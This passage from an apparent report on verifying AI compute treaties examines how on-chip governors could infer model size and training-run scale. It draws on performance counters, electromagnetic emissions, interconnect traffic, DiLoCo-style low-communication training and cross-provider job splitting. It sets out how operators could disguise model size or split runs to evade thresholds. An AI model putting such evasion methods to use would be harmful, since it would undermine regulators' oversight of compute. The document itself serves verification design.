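Without the launch arguments, a governor would have to rely on performance counters, which record amounts of work instead of matrix shapes. One counter is rarely enough to infer the shape. For example, multiplying four tokens by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 134 million FLOP, and so does multiplying one token by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, which has four times as many weights. A counter for loaded bytes distinguishes the two because, in a 16-bit format, the chip loads about 34 megabytes for the smaller matrix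 and about 134 megabytes for the larger one.

Some ambiguity would remain even with both counters, but not all of it matters. For example, a 2,048 × 8,192 matrix would give almost the same readings as the 4,096 × 4,096 one, but the two have the same number of weights, so a governor that only has to estimate size could ignore the difference.

### Checking a claimed size

A governor may not need to measure the model's size if the operator declares it. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check such claims from performance counters without reading the model's weights or its users' requests. Their code, published as sept-usc's *Wave*, collects the counters with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for profiling individual kernels. These measure, among other things, floating-point work in matrix multiplications and the bytes loaded during the first step of attention. The researchers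 compare the loaded bytes with the values theory predicts for a given design.

Wave then searches for a counterexample. To check a claim that a model has at least 7 billion weights, it looks for dimensions that fit the counter readings but give a smaller model. If none exist, the claim holds. For a claim that a model has at most 7 billion weights, it looks for a larger model that fits.

This search follows the definition of local knowledge, under which a governor knows that a model meets a minimum size only if every model that could have produced the governor's record is at least that large. Finding a smaller model that fits the counters does not prove that the operator is running it, since the declared model may fit as well. If the search finds no smaller model that fits, the conclusion is only as reliable as the range of designs searched, because the true model could have an unusual design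 outside that range.

In the tests, the researchers set the claimed size at 0.75 or 1.25 times the true size, so they knew in advance which claims were false.

| Claim | Example for a model with 8 billion weights | Correct result | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum at 0.75 times the true size | "At least 6 billion" | No smaller model fits | An honest operator comes under suspicion |
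| Minimum at 1.25 times | "At least 10 billion" | A smaller model fits | A false claim passes |
| Maximum at 0.75 times | "At most 6 billion" | A larger model fits | A false claim passes |
| Maximum at 1.25 times | "At most 10 billion" | No larger model fits | An honest operator comes under suspicion |

The researchers tested the minimum on several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, using three NVIDIA GPUs: the consumer RTX 4090 and RTX 5080, and the H100. Each model generated two tokens, and Wave checked the claim against the counters for the second token. The test of the maximum was narrower, with 14 configurations of layers of a single size (width 1,024). The researchers had disguised the size to some degree in 13 of them.

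The repository's documentation defines the possible errors but does not state how often they occurred or how much the profiling slowed the models. The tests also don't show how Wave handles smaller discrepancies, because the true model in the false claims was either 20% smaller than the stated minimum or 33% larger than the stated maximum. An operator who exceeded a cap by 5% would be harder to catch.

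The two kinds of claim suit different situations. Xu and colleagues designed the minimum for customers of cloud services. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain that a company may secretly replace the model it advertises with a cheaper one, which customers can hardly detect from the answers alone. Such a company wants its model to look larger than it is, but it saves little money if that takes as much work as running the larger model.

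A treaty would more often need to verify a maximum model size than a minimum. A cheat would then want the model to look smaller than it is, and would have a stronger incentive to disguise it because the larger model is the purpose of cheating. The evidence for this case is also weaker. The feed-forward matrices in the test had about 4 million weights each, compared with 872 million in the largest Llama 3 model.

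An on-chip governor would also need its own way to read the counters, because Nsight Compute runs on the host. Profiling every kernel could slow the model severely. But checking the model's size takes only a few forward passes, so the governor could profile briefly at random moments.

### What physical signals reveal about structure

Physical signals can carry some of the same information as matrix shapes. Each layer uses the chip's memory and arithmetic circuits in a particular pattern, which affects the electromagnetic field around the chip. Most of the research on this comes from computer security, where researchers want to learn what an attacker could steal. The magnetic sensor Maia and Xiao used had to touch the GPU's power cable.

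In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered more detail from much farther away. They recorded 141,000 inference runs on five consumer GPUs and trained a neural network to reconstruct each model's design from the signal. The network identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the older method. It estimated each layer's settings, such as the width of a transformer layer, with 94.0% accuracy. The method still worked at six meters and through a concrete wall, but accuracy dropped steeply beyond that distance.

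These figures don't translate directly into errors in model size, because a transformer's weights grow roughly with the square of its width. An estimate of twice the true width gives a model about four times too large. But nearly all the layers of a language model are identical, so if the method misjudged a few at random, a verifier could correct them by comparing them with the rest.

A harder problem is that accuracy drops on unfamiliar hardware and software. When Xiao and colleagues trained their method on one generation of GPUs and tested it on another, it identified layers with 70.5% accuracy on average. A version trained only on models running in PyTorch was 66.9% accurate on models running in TensorFlow, another framework. Adding TensorFlow examples to the training data raised this to 95.0%. The classifiers that detect training workloads worked much better on unfamiliar chips, perhaps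 because they rely on a few broad patterns instead of the details of each layer.

The method also recognizes only kinds of layers and settings that appear in its training data. Most of the models were image-recognition networks or fairly small transformers such as BERT. Xiao and colleagues expect the method to work on larger language models because the attention and feed-forward parts of a Llama model were visible in the signal. But they note that large models often run on several GPUs, each of which handles different layers and gives off its own signal.

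Horvath and colleagues found a different clue to size. In emissions from a GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, each generated token was visible as a separate forward pass. Larger batches made each pass take longer, though not in proportion. The number of tokens is exactly what a governor lacks when it has only telemetry. Combined with a trustworthy count of operations, it would give an estimate of the model's size:

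weights ≈ FLOP ÷ (2 × tokens processed).

For example, if a chip performed 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP while processing 100,000 tokens, the model would have about 8 billion weights. The governor would still need the batch size, because one forward pass can produce a token for each of many users.

The weights are much better protected than the structure. In their long-distance test on the language model, Horvath and colleagues used two million recordings from one meter away to try to recover single weights, and they assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each one. They say that extracting a full model is still challenging and that the long-distance attack is not yet practical. A verifier wouldn't need the weights to confirm a model's size, but the owner might reasonably object to a sensor that could reveal the entire design.

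These signals are attractive for a treaty mainly because they don't depend on the operator. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that an outside probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. The probe would therefore supplement a governor on the chip and could be used to check the governor's estimate of the model's structure.

### A model split across many chips

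All of these methods become less informative when a chip holds only part of a model. Meta's published configuration for training the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model combined three ways of dividing the work:

- Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix among several chips, in this case eight. They work on the same layer at the same time and combine their results.
- Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different groups of chips, called stages. Llama 3 had 16 stages, and each passed its results on to the next.
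- Data parallelism makes several copies of the whole arrangement, here 128, and gives each copy different training examples.

One copy of the model therefore occupied 8 × 16 = 128 chips, and the full run used 128 × 128 = 16,384. Each chip held about

405 billion ÷ 128 ≈ 3.2 billion weights.

A governor that treated its chip's share of the model as the whole would underestimate the model's size by a factor of 128. Counting operations would not correct the mistake, because the chip also does only about 1/128 of the arithmetic for each token.

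The shapes are more informative. The table compares the full model with a chip in a middle stage and with Llama 3.2 3B, a complete model that also has about 3.2 billion weights.

| | Full Llama 3 405B | One chip's part of it | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 16,384 | 3,072 |
| Feed-forward width | 53,248 | 6,656 | 8,192 |
| Layers | 126 | 8 | 28 |
| Weights | 405 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |

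In a 16-bit format, the weights take up 6.4 gigabytes on the chip in both of the last two columns, so memory use could not distinguish them. The matrix shapes easily could. The chip in the large run sees the model's full width, because tensor parallelism splits the matrices but each chip still needs the complete list of numbers for every token. (The width happens to equal the number of GPUs in the run.)

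The feed-forward part normally lengthens each token's list of numbers, but on this chip it shortens the list from 16,384 to 6,656. This suggests that the chip has only a slice of each matrix. Link traffic also suggests this, because the chip has to add its results to those of seven others before it can continue. A governor that observed this exchange could multiply the chip's share of a layer's weights by eight to estimate the full layer at about 3.2 billion weights. The eight chips together hold eight such layers, or about 25.5 billion weights.

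That gives a minimum size for the model. If a treaty capped models at 20 billion weights, the governor would have strong evidence of a violation without any information about the other stages. Whether the model broke a cap of 100 billion would depend on how many stages there were.

| Stages | Layers, at eight per stage | Weights in the layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 102 billion |
| 16 | 128 | 408 billion |
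| 32 | 256 | 816 billion |

(Meta's model has 126 layers because the first and last stages have seven each.) A chip in the middle receives numbers from the previous stage, processes them and sends the results to the next. During the backward pass, gradients travel in the other direction. If the same numbers arrived at the same times, the chip's record would be identical in all three rows. The governor could detect that other stages existed but not how many.

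The timing of a chip's work may offer a clue to the model's size. Pipelines divide each batch into smaller ones so that all the stages can work at once. In one standard schedule, the number of forward passes a chip completes before the first gradients reach it equals the number of stages from its own to the last. A chip in the fifth of 16 stages would complete 12. This count doesn't reveal the four earlier stages, and the method works only for that schedule. Meta changed the usual schedule for Llama 3 so that its engineers could adjust the number of small batches more freely, not to hide the model's size.

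Developers' design habits are another clue. Llama 3 8B has one layer for every 128 units of width, and the 70-billion-weight version has one for every 102. At similar proportions, a model with a width of 16,384 would have between 128 and 160 layers and roughly 410 to 510 billion weights. The true figure is just outside that range. But developers don't have to follow the proportions of earlier models, and one who knew that inspectors relied on them could choose others.

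The information available on one chip also depends on how the developer splits the model. An operator could serve the same 405-billion-weight model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s, using tensor parallelism alone. Each chip would then hold about 51 gigabytes of weights, including a slice of each of the 126 layers. A governor could count the layers in its launch log and multiply the chip's share of the weights by eight to estimate the model's full size.

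In another common method, the fullest form of ZeRO, each chip stores a small share of every layer and collects the rest from other chips before using that layer. The complete matrices pass through every chip, one layer after another. The governor could therefore measure the size of the whole model from its launch log, even though the chip stores only a small part of the model.

### Total and active weights

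Mixture-of-experts models have both a total and an active number of weights. In each layer, a small component called the router selects a few experts for each token. The total includes the weights of every expert, while the active number includes only the weights used for one token.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1.04 trillion weights in total but only 32 billion active ones. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, this took

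6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the total would give nearly 10²⁶, which would wrongly place the model far above the European threshold of 10²⁵. An agreement that caps the number of weights would have to specify which count applies, and a governor would have to measure that count.

When the whole model is on one chip, a long enough record can reveal both. The gpt-oss-120b model has 128 experts in each layer and uses four for each token, so only about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights are active. A count of arithmetic per token measures the active weights. To find the total, the governor has to see which experts the chip uses over time. If every expert were equally likely and each token's selection were independent, the share of a layer's experts used after *t* tokens would be

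1 − (1 − 4/128)ᵗ.

This comes to about 3% after one token, 27% after ten and 96% after 100. Real routers select some experts more often than others, so the least used could take much longer to appear. A check based on the bytes loaded for one token, like Wave's test of minimum size, would come closer to measuring the active weights than the total.

Developers usually spread a large model's experts over many chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism. For Kimi K2, Moonshot divided the experts among 16 chips and split the layers into a pipeline of 16 stages. Each layer has 384 experts that the router can choose from, so each chip held 24 of them for each layer in its stage.

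The router reveals more about the missing experts than the chip's own memory does. It multiplies each token's list of 7,168 numbers by a 7,168 × 384 matrix to produce one score for every expert. Chips in this arrangement normally have their own copy of the router, so a governor could see that there were 384 experts even though only 24 were local. It could also see that the program sent each token to eight of them and to one more that every token uses. If all the experts were the same size, with about 44 million weights each, a layer would have

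384 × 44 million ≈ 16.9 billion weights in selectable experts,

of which each token would use about 0.35 billion, plus the 44 million in the shared expert. The governor could therefore estimate the total and active weights of each layer. It still couldn't count the layers in other stages, so both figures for the whole model would remain uncertain.

Some serving systems split the model further, running attention on one group of chips and the experts on another. A chip that runs experts can receive tokens that the router has already sorted, so its record may not contain the router's scores. Without them, a governor that found 24 experts on its chip could not tell whether they were the full set or a sixteenth of it.

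## Telling whether the chip belongs to a larger training run

Compute thresholds apply to whole training runs, so a governor that has detected training on its chip must still determine how many other chips, if any, are training the same model. An H100 at half its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month. A month-long run on 700 such chips would therefore stay below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but one on 800 would exceed it.

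Chips that train together have to communicate, so it seems plausible that a governor could recognize a large run from the traffic on its own chip's links. For that to work, four things have to be true:

- The chips in a large run exchange data during training.
- A governor can tell this exchange from other traffic.
- The traffic depends on how many chips take part.
- The exchange happens often enough to appear in the governor's record.

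### What cooperating chips send each other

Developers normally train a large model in one data center because every optimizer step exchanges gradients among all the accelerators, as Reddy (2026) explains in *A Link Budget for Learning*. The content of the traffic depends on how the developer divides the work. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give simple formulas for the two main kinds of data:

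activations = tokens × width of the model × bytes per number

gradient = number of weights × bytes per number.

Chips that split a model's layers or matrices among themselves mostly exchange activations and their gradients. Chips that hold copies of the same weights and train on different examples exchange weight gradients. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, each transfer of activations for 8,192 tokens is 67 megabytes, and the weight gradient is 14 gigabytes.

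The exchange of weight gradients is strong evidence that a chip is training with others. A chip that trains alone updates its weights with the gradient it has just computed. In data-parallel training, all the chips apply the same combined gradient so that their copies of the model stay identical. A governor with a full record could therefore detect that the update came partly from outside the chip.

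Chips in the same training run may not always need to communicate during training. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, point to a 2024 method that trains the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combines them afterwards. Chips training different experts have nothing to exchange until the end. But nobody had tried this at close to the scale of a frontier model, so it still seems safe to assume that chips in the largest runs need to communicate.

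### Recognizing the exchange

Large models need several chips for inference as well as training, so traffic between chips is not in itself a sign of training. It can help identify training only if it looks different from inference traffic.

Rahman and Tajdari tested this on servers with up to eight data center GPUs. Their data included 72 runs in which each GPU held a full copy of the model and 152 in which the GPUs divided the model's data among themselves. They also tried four families of disguised training on several GPUs. For each family, they trained the classifier on ordinary workloads and all the other disguises, then tested it on the family they had left out. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training in every family. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads had detected between 72% and 100% of the multi-GPU cases, so including other disguises in the training data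 helped. On a single GPU, detection of new disguises averaged about 94%, excluding those designed with knowledge of how the classifier works.

Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognize the exchanges between GPUs in multi-GPU training. It had no readings of NVLink traffic, so it can only have recognized them through their effects on power, utilization and traffic with the host. A governor that could read NVLink traffic could test for these exchanges more directly, by looking for a transfer that happens once per optimizer update and stays the same size however many tokens are in the batch.

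All of these runs took place inside one server. Large runs also use slower networks between servers, which Rahman and Tajdari did not test, although they expect training to remain distinctive there. Their classifier is designed only to detect whether a GPU is training, not to estimate how many others are involved, so it would ideally give runs on eight GPUs and 8,000 GPUs the same label.

### How an all-reduce works

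The standard way to combine gradients is an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from every chip and gives each chip the total. In the common ring version, each chip sends data only to the next chip in a circle and receives data only from the previous one.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) illustrates the method with three GPUs. Suppose their gradients are (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), so the total is (12, 15, 18). In the first phase, each GPU passes one number to its neighbor, which adds its own number in the same position and passes the result on. After two steps, each GPU holds one of the three finished sums. In the second phase, the GPUs pass the finished sums around the ring, and after two more steps they all have the total. Each GPU has sent four numbers, or 4/3 the size of its gradient.

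With *N* chips, each gradient is cut into *N* chunks, and every chip sends *N* − 1 chunks in each phase:

data sent = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × size of the gradient.

The table applies this to the 14-gigabyte gradient of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Chips in the ring | Data sent ÷ gradient size | Data sent per update | Size of each chunk | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14.0 GB | 7 GB | 2 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 24.5 GB | 1.75 GB | 14 |
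| 64 | 1.969 | 27.6 GB | 219 MB | 126 |
| 1,024 | 1.998 | 28.0 GB | 13.7 MB | 2,046 |
| 16,384 | 1.9999 | 28.0 GB | 0.85 MB | 32,766 |

The volume of traffic hardly changes once the ring has more than a few dozen chips. Rearranging the formula gives

*N* = 2 ÷ (2 − data sent ÷ gradient size).

A governor that measured the ratio with an error of 1% could easily identify a ring of eight chips, because its estimate would fall between 7.5 and 8.6. For a ring of 1,024, the same error could put the estimate anywhere from 91 upwards. Rings of 700 and 800 chips, which fall on either side of the treaty limit, differ in volume by only about 0.02%. Volume is therefore least informative for large runs, which are the ones a regulator cares about.

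### Other clues to the number of chips

The last two columns of the table look more promising. Chunk size is inversely proportional to the number of chips, *N*, and the number of steps rises almost in proportion to *N*. A governor that knew the software was using a simple ring could estimate *N* from either.

But the chip would have to know which method is in use. *GC3* (2022), which describes a compiler for communication between GPUs, compares the ring with an all-pairs exchange, in which every chip sends a chunk directly to every other. The all-pairs exchange moves the same volume of data in two steps, however many chips there are. A tree, in which chips combine results from pairs of branches, takes a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of *N*. The software can also spread a ring over several parallel channels, which changes the size of the messages.

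NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, switches between ring and tree depending on the load. *Snoopie* (2026), which presents a tool for displaying traffic between GPUs, shows that NCCL's tree becomes a chain within one server. Chips in the middle of the chain send twice the size of the gradient and chips at the ends send it once, however long the chain is. A chip that sent exactly one gradient's worth of data could therefore be at the end of a chain of eight or in a ring of two. For large gradients, a ring is a reasonable guess. *SpCCL* (2026) compared the two methods on messages of about 50 and 500 megabytes, and the ring was faster both times.

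The addresses of a chip's partners are another clue. They reveal every member of the group in an all-pairs exchange, but only two neighbors in a ring. A governor might do better with the launch arguments. In the procedure that *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes, each GPU uses the number of GPUs in the ring to work out where to send its data, so the software on every chip normally has that number. Using it would be the easiest way to count the group's members, provided that the software doesn't report a false number.

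### Why a group may be smaller than the run

Even an exact count may cover only part of a run. Meta's largest Llama 3 run divided the model among 128 chips and trained 128 copies of it, using 16,384 chips in total. A chip only needs to combine weight gradients with the chips that hold the same part of the model, so its group had just 128 members. Each chip also exchanged data with seven others that held other pieces of the same matrices. A governor could multiply the two group sizes to infer that the run used at least 128 × 8 = 1,024 chips, but this estimate leaves out the factor of 16 from the pipeline stages.

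Seferis and Fist describe gradient exchange as hierarchical, with chips first adding up gradients inside each server and then across servers. Suppose 1,024 chips in 128 servers do this, and each chip handles an eighth of the gradient between servers. A chip then sends

1.75 + (1/8) × 2 × 127/128 ≈ 1.998

times the size of the gradient. This is the same total as in a single ring of 1,024, but seven-eighths of the traffic stays among eight chips. If one chip in each server handled all the outside traffic, the other seven would never communicate beyond their own server.

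Some networks add the gradients in the switches that connect the chips. *SpCCL* notes that algorithms such as CollNet, NCCL's method for doing this, need specialized hardware. Each chip sends its gradient to the switch once and receives the total once. If the same totals arrived at the same times, the chip's record would be the same whether eight chips took part or 8,000. Under the definition of local knowledge, the chip would know that something outside had changed its gradient, but not how many chips had contributed.

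### Training with rare exchanges

So far, the exchange has followed every optimizer step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which makes it much less frequent. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, explain the original method:

1. Several groups of chips, called learners, start with the same weights. Each trains its own copy on different data for *H* steps, using an ordinary optimizer such as Adam.
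2. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result is the outer gradient.
3. The system averages the outer gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights.
4. All the learners continue from the new shared weights.

For example, if a model has a single weight of 1.0 and two learners training separately reach 0.8 and 0.6, the outer gradients are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. In the simplest version, the new shared weight is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

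The first learner calculated 0.8 and then received 0.7. It would also have received 0.7 if there had been ten other learners whose weights averaged 0.69. If a central computer does the averaging and sends back only the result, the first learner's record is the same in both cases. Before the exchange, its record is also the same as if it were training alone.

DiLoCo reduces the total data exchanged by a factor of about *H*, but developers can't make *H* as large as they like. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift further apart as they take more separate steps, which makes their average less useful and the final model worse.

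### A 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run of this kind at the time. Volunteers around the world trained a 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, this took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and nearly 50 times the threshold for advance approval.

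Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs, and up to 20 participants contributed to each update. They trained separately for 20 minutes, or 30 optimizer steps, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. They compressed their updates more than 146-fold by sending only the largest changes, at two bits each, and saving the rest for later rounds. The finished model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on several standard tests and somewhat worse on others, although Meta had trained its model on nearly twice as many tokens.

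For a governor, this schedule creates long gaps. A 30-second window at a random moment has a 92% chance of missing the exchange completely:

(1,200 − 30) ÷ 1,270 ≈ 0.92.

A ten-minute record would still miss the exchange 47% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s, had gaps of about 38 minutes between exchanges. A governor that recorded continuously for an hour would capture at least part of an exchange in either run.

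The governor would detect constant traffic even in the gaps, because the eight GPUs in each server divided the model among themselves. It could correctly infer that its chip was training with seven others. But if it treated those eight chips as the whole run, it would underestimate the total compute by a factor of about 17, the average number of participants per round.

The exchange may be easier to notice than its small size suggests. During each one, the software moved Adam's averages to the host's memory to make room for other data, then moved them back. If these averages were 32-bit numbers, each GPU moved about 72 gigabytes in each direction, which once-a-second telemetry could probably detect. Saving a checkpoint can also cause a pause and a burst of outgoing data, but only an exchange brings back weights that the chip did not calculate. Copies of the memory would show these weights.

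### Frequent but thin traffic

Other versions of DiLoCo spread the exchange out. Douillard, Rush and colleagues divide the model into 24 fragments and send one at every step, so the traffic is nearly constant but light. They simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips busy 95% of the time. Ordinary data-parallel training needed 198 gigabits per second, while their method with 4-bit numbers needed 0.84.

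They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in different parts of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary on Google DeepMind's website, reports that the connections between the four regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. The method hardly lowers model quality. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1% after data-parallel training.

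In this system, the learners normally don't communicate with each other. After each step, a learner's chips copy the updated model to their host computers' memory. The syncer, a central program running on ordinary processors, collects a fragment from each available learner, combines the fragments and sends back the result. A governor could detect data going to the host and altered weights coming back, but the other learners' addresses would not appear on its chip's links.

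A governor that can read both its own learner's outer gradient and the plain average across all learners could estimate the number of learners, *M*, by comparing the two lengths. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the outer gradients of different learners point in almost unrelated directions, so the average is shorter than each of them by a factor of about √*M*. With eight learners, it would be about 35% as long. But this shrinking made the outer optimizer harder to tune, so for most of the model the researchers used a way of averaging that preserves the length, which also removes the clue.

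Covenant's design is more revealing because each participant downloaded every selected update from a storage service and combined them itself, rather than relying on a central program. If the updates reached the accelerator separately, a governor could count them.

The number of participants may change during a run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues temporarily increased the number of learners from four to as many as 16 to use spare chips. At least 70 different participants contributed to Covenant at some point. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), learners keep their copies only approximately in agreement, without an exact exchange among all of them in every round. An accurate count from one round could therefore miss much of the run.

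### One run divided among several providers

A developer could also try to stay below a threshold by dividing a run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up large bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. The jobs can follow one another, each starting from the weights the last one produced, or run at the same time and exchange updates. A chip's record of its own job doesn't include the compute used by earlier jobs or by jobs running at the same time.

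Seferis and Fist propose to detect this from the records of the cloud companies, with a procedure that has three main steps:

1. **Sort the jobs.** The provider compares each job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers with set limits. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. A job also counts as training if the customer declares it as such.
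2. **Combine related jobs.** For each customer, the system adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another, and of simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a certain amount of data.
3. **Flag large totals.** If the combined compute or speed exceeds a limit, inspectors take a closer look.

The limits for single jobs must be well below the legal threshold, because several small jobs can add up to a large one. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per job. They set the speed limit low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. Spreading 10²⁶ FLOP over three years gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly 2,100 H100s at half their peak speed.

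The proposal assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. It also requires each company to have a reliable way to recognize training. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the defense fails if customers can disguise training as something else, and they present their classifier as a way to recognize it. An on-chip governor could do the same job, and it would be useful for it to count its chip's operations as well.

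Seferis and Fist support their proposal with reasoning, not experiments. Their main argument is that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the compute, speed and bandwidth that training needs. This is convincing for compute but weaker for bandwidth, because low-communication methods reduce how much bandwidth training needs. Seferis and Fist replied that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a large, regular flow of data. They also noted that researchers had tested such methods only on models with up to a billion weights, using four servers.

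Covenant has since gone well beyond that by exchanging updates every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold. Compared with sending full gradients at every step, this reduces the data in each participant's updates by a factor of more than 4,000. Each update is still about 2 gigabytes, which adds up to about 130 gigabytes a day per participant. A cloud company could measure this traffic, but it might not stand out from that of a customer that serves users. Covenant's participants were also independent, so adding up each customer's jobs would not have connected them. Investigators would have needed to trace the updates through the shared storage service.

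Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train frontier models with almost no communication between the parts, and that detection would be even harder if the parts were small. They therefore argue that governments should follow the research closely, and that hardware-based attestation, in which chips certify what they have run, might become necessary.

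## Facts that must come from outside the chip

Even a complete and accurate record of one chip leaves out facts that many rules depend on. The table lists six of them.

| Missing fact | Who could supply it | What the governor could check |
|---|---|---|
| True time | A trusted time server | That the answer is fresh and has the right signature |
| Location | Servers at known places, or inspectors | The maximum distance to each server |
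| Identity of its peers | The manufacturer or a treaty body, with a list of genuine devices | That each peer holds the secret key of a listed device |
| Total compute of the run | The governors of the other chips | That each figure comes from a genuine governor and counts only once |
| Purpose of the job | The operator, its staff or its customers | Whether the computation fits the stated purpose |
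| Meaning of the rule's terms | The parties to the agreement | That the parties signed the definition it applies |

### Time and location

A chip can count its own clock cycles, but it cannot work out the date from that count. Counting stops when the power is off, and the length of a cycle varies with the clock speed. Rules often depend on the date, for instance when a permit expires or a limit applies to each calendar year. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor to have a reliable real-time clock.

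A trusted server could set that clock. The governor sends it a fresh random number, and the server returns the number with the current time and a signature. Nobody could have prepared this reply in advance. If it arrives 50 milliseconds after the request, the signed time is at most 50 milliseconds old. An operator could delay the reply, but the governor would measure the longer wait and widen its margin of error.

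Similar methods can date a piece of data. A result that depends on a random number the verifier released at noon can't have been produced before noon, and a file whose hash the verifier received at noon must have existed by then. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists timing constraints like these among the ways to make a false training record harder to produce.

A server can check a chip's location by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the chip answers a random challenge within 10 milliseconds, the signals have traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Extra delay can only make a chip appear farther away, so the method can prove that a chip is inside a region but not that it is outside one. Petrie and colleagues expect the method to identify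 roughly the country, or a much smaller area if the server is close by. A governor could also delay its replies so that they confirm the permitted region without revealing the exact site.

Such a test locates whichever device holds the chip's secret key, so a thief who copied the key could answer from somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting this key as the main security requirement. It rates the method as highly feasible within two to four years. Inspectors could also establish a chip's location by visiting data centers and reading the chips' identifiers, with less than a year of preparation.

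### Identifying the other chips

A governor can observe that its chip exchanges data with another device, but the traffic alone does not show whether that device has a working governor. Petrie and Aarne would give each governor a private key, which never leaves the device, and a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The chips then form a group in seven steps:

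1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, using a unique identifier for each.
2. Each governor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which its own chip will send data.
3. It gets their public keys, either from an outside authority that has to approve the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It creates a random session key to encrypt everything its chip sends.
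5. It encrypts this session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the authority approved the connection.
7. From then on, they use the session key to decrypt the data that arrives.

The list of public keys must come from outside the chip. A governor cannot determine from its own record which keys belong to genuine devices, so somebody has to vouch for them. Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer to do this in most cases. For a treaty, they suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them.

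The encryption can also limit the size of a group, because chips outside it can't read the data. But each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, which saves work when many chips need the same data. An attacker who broke into one device could therefore read, and perhaps forge, messages from every chip that sends data to it. Network switches that add up gradients would need their own governors, because they must decrypt the data before adding it.

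### Why one chip's count is not enough

Suppose a rule limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, and an H100 works at 40% of its peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second. In a year of 31.5 million seconds, it performs

0.4 × 989 × 10¹² × 31.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.25 × 10²² FLOP.

To reach the threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (1.25 × 10²²) ≈ 8,000 chip-years.

A developer could reach the threshold with 8,000 H100s in a year or 32,000 in three months. A single H100 would need about 8,000 years, or 3,200 at the more optimistic rate that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty. If every governor compared only its own count with the threshold, none would raise an alarm.

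A lower compute limit for each chip would not distinguish a large training run from a small one. A 10²⁶ FLOP run spread over 100,000 H100s takes about a month, and each chip contributes 10²¹ FLOP. A chip that spent the same month training a small model by itself would reach the same count.

The missing information exists, but it is spread over many chips. Halpern and Moses, whose definition of local knowledge applies to a single chip, call what a group could learn by pooling its records distributed knowledge. In the terms used for accelerators:

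group *G* has distributed knowledge of *F* in situation *s* if and only if *F* is true in every possible situation *s′* where record*ᵢ*(*s′*) = record*ᵢ*(*s*) for every chip *i* in *G*.

For the 8,000 chips that trained together for a year, each chip's own record is consistent with the other chips having done far less work. The pooled records rule that out because they include every chip's count. They can also show that the chips worked on the same model. If chip 1's record contains a block of data that it sent, and chip 2's record shows the same block arriving, the two records together prove a link that neither could prove alone.

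Pooling records from several chips can rule out a situation only if at least one chip's record would have been different in that situation. Pooling therefore can't distinguish between two possible purposes of a job if every chip would have done the same work for both. The pool also covers only its member chips. If their records show data arriving from an unknown machine, they show that something outside the pool contributed, but not how much computation produced that data.

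### Counting operations across many chips

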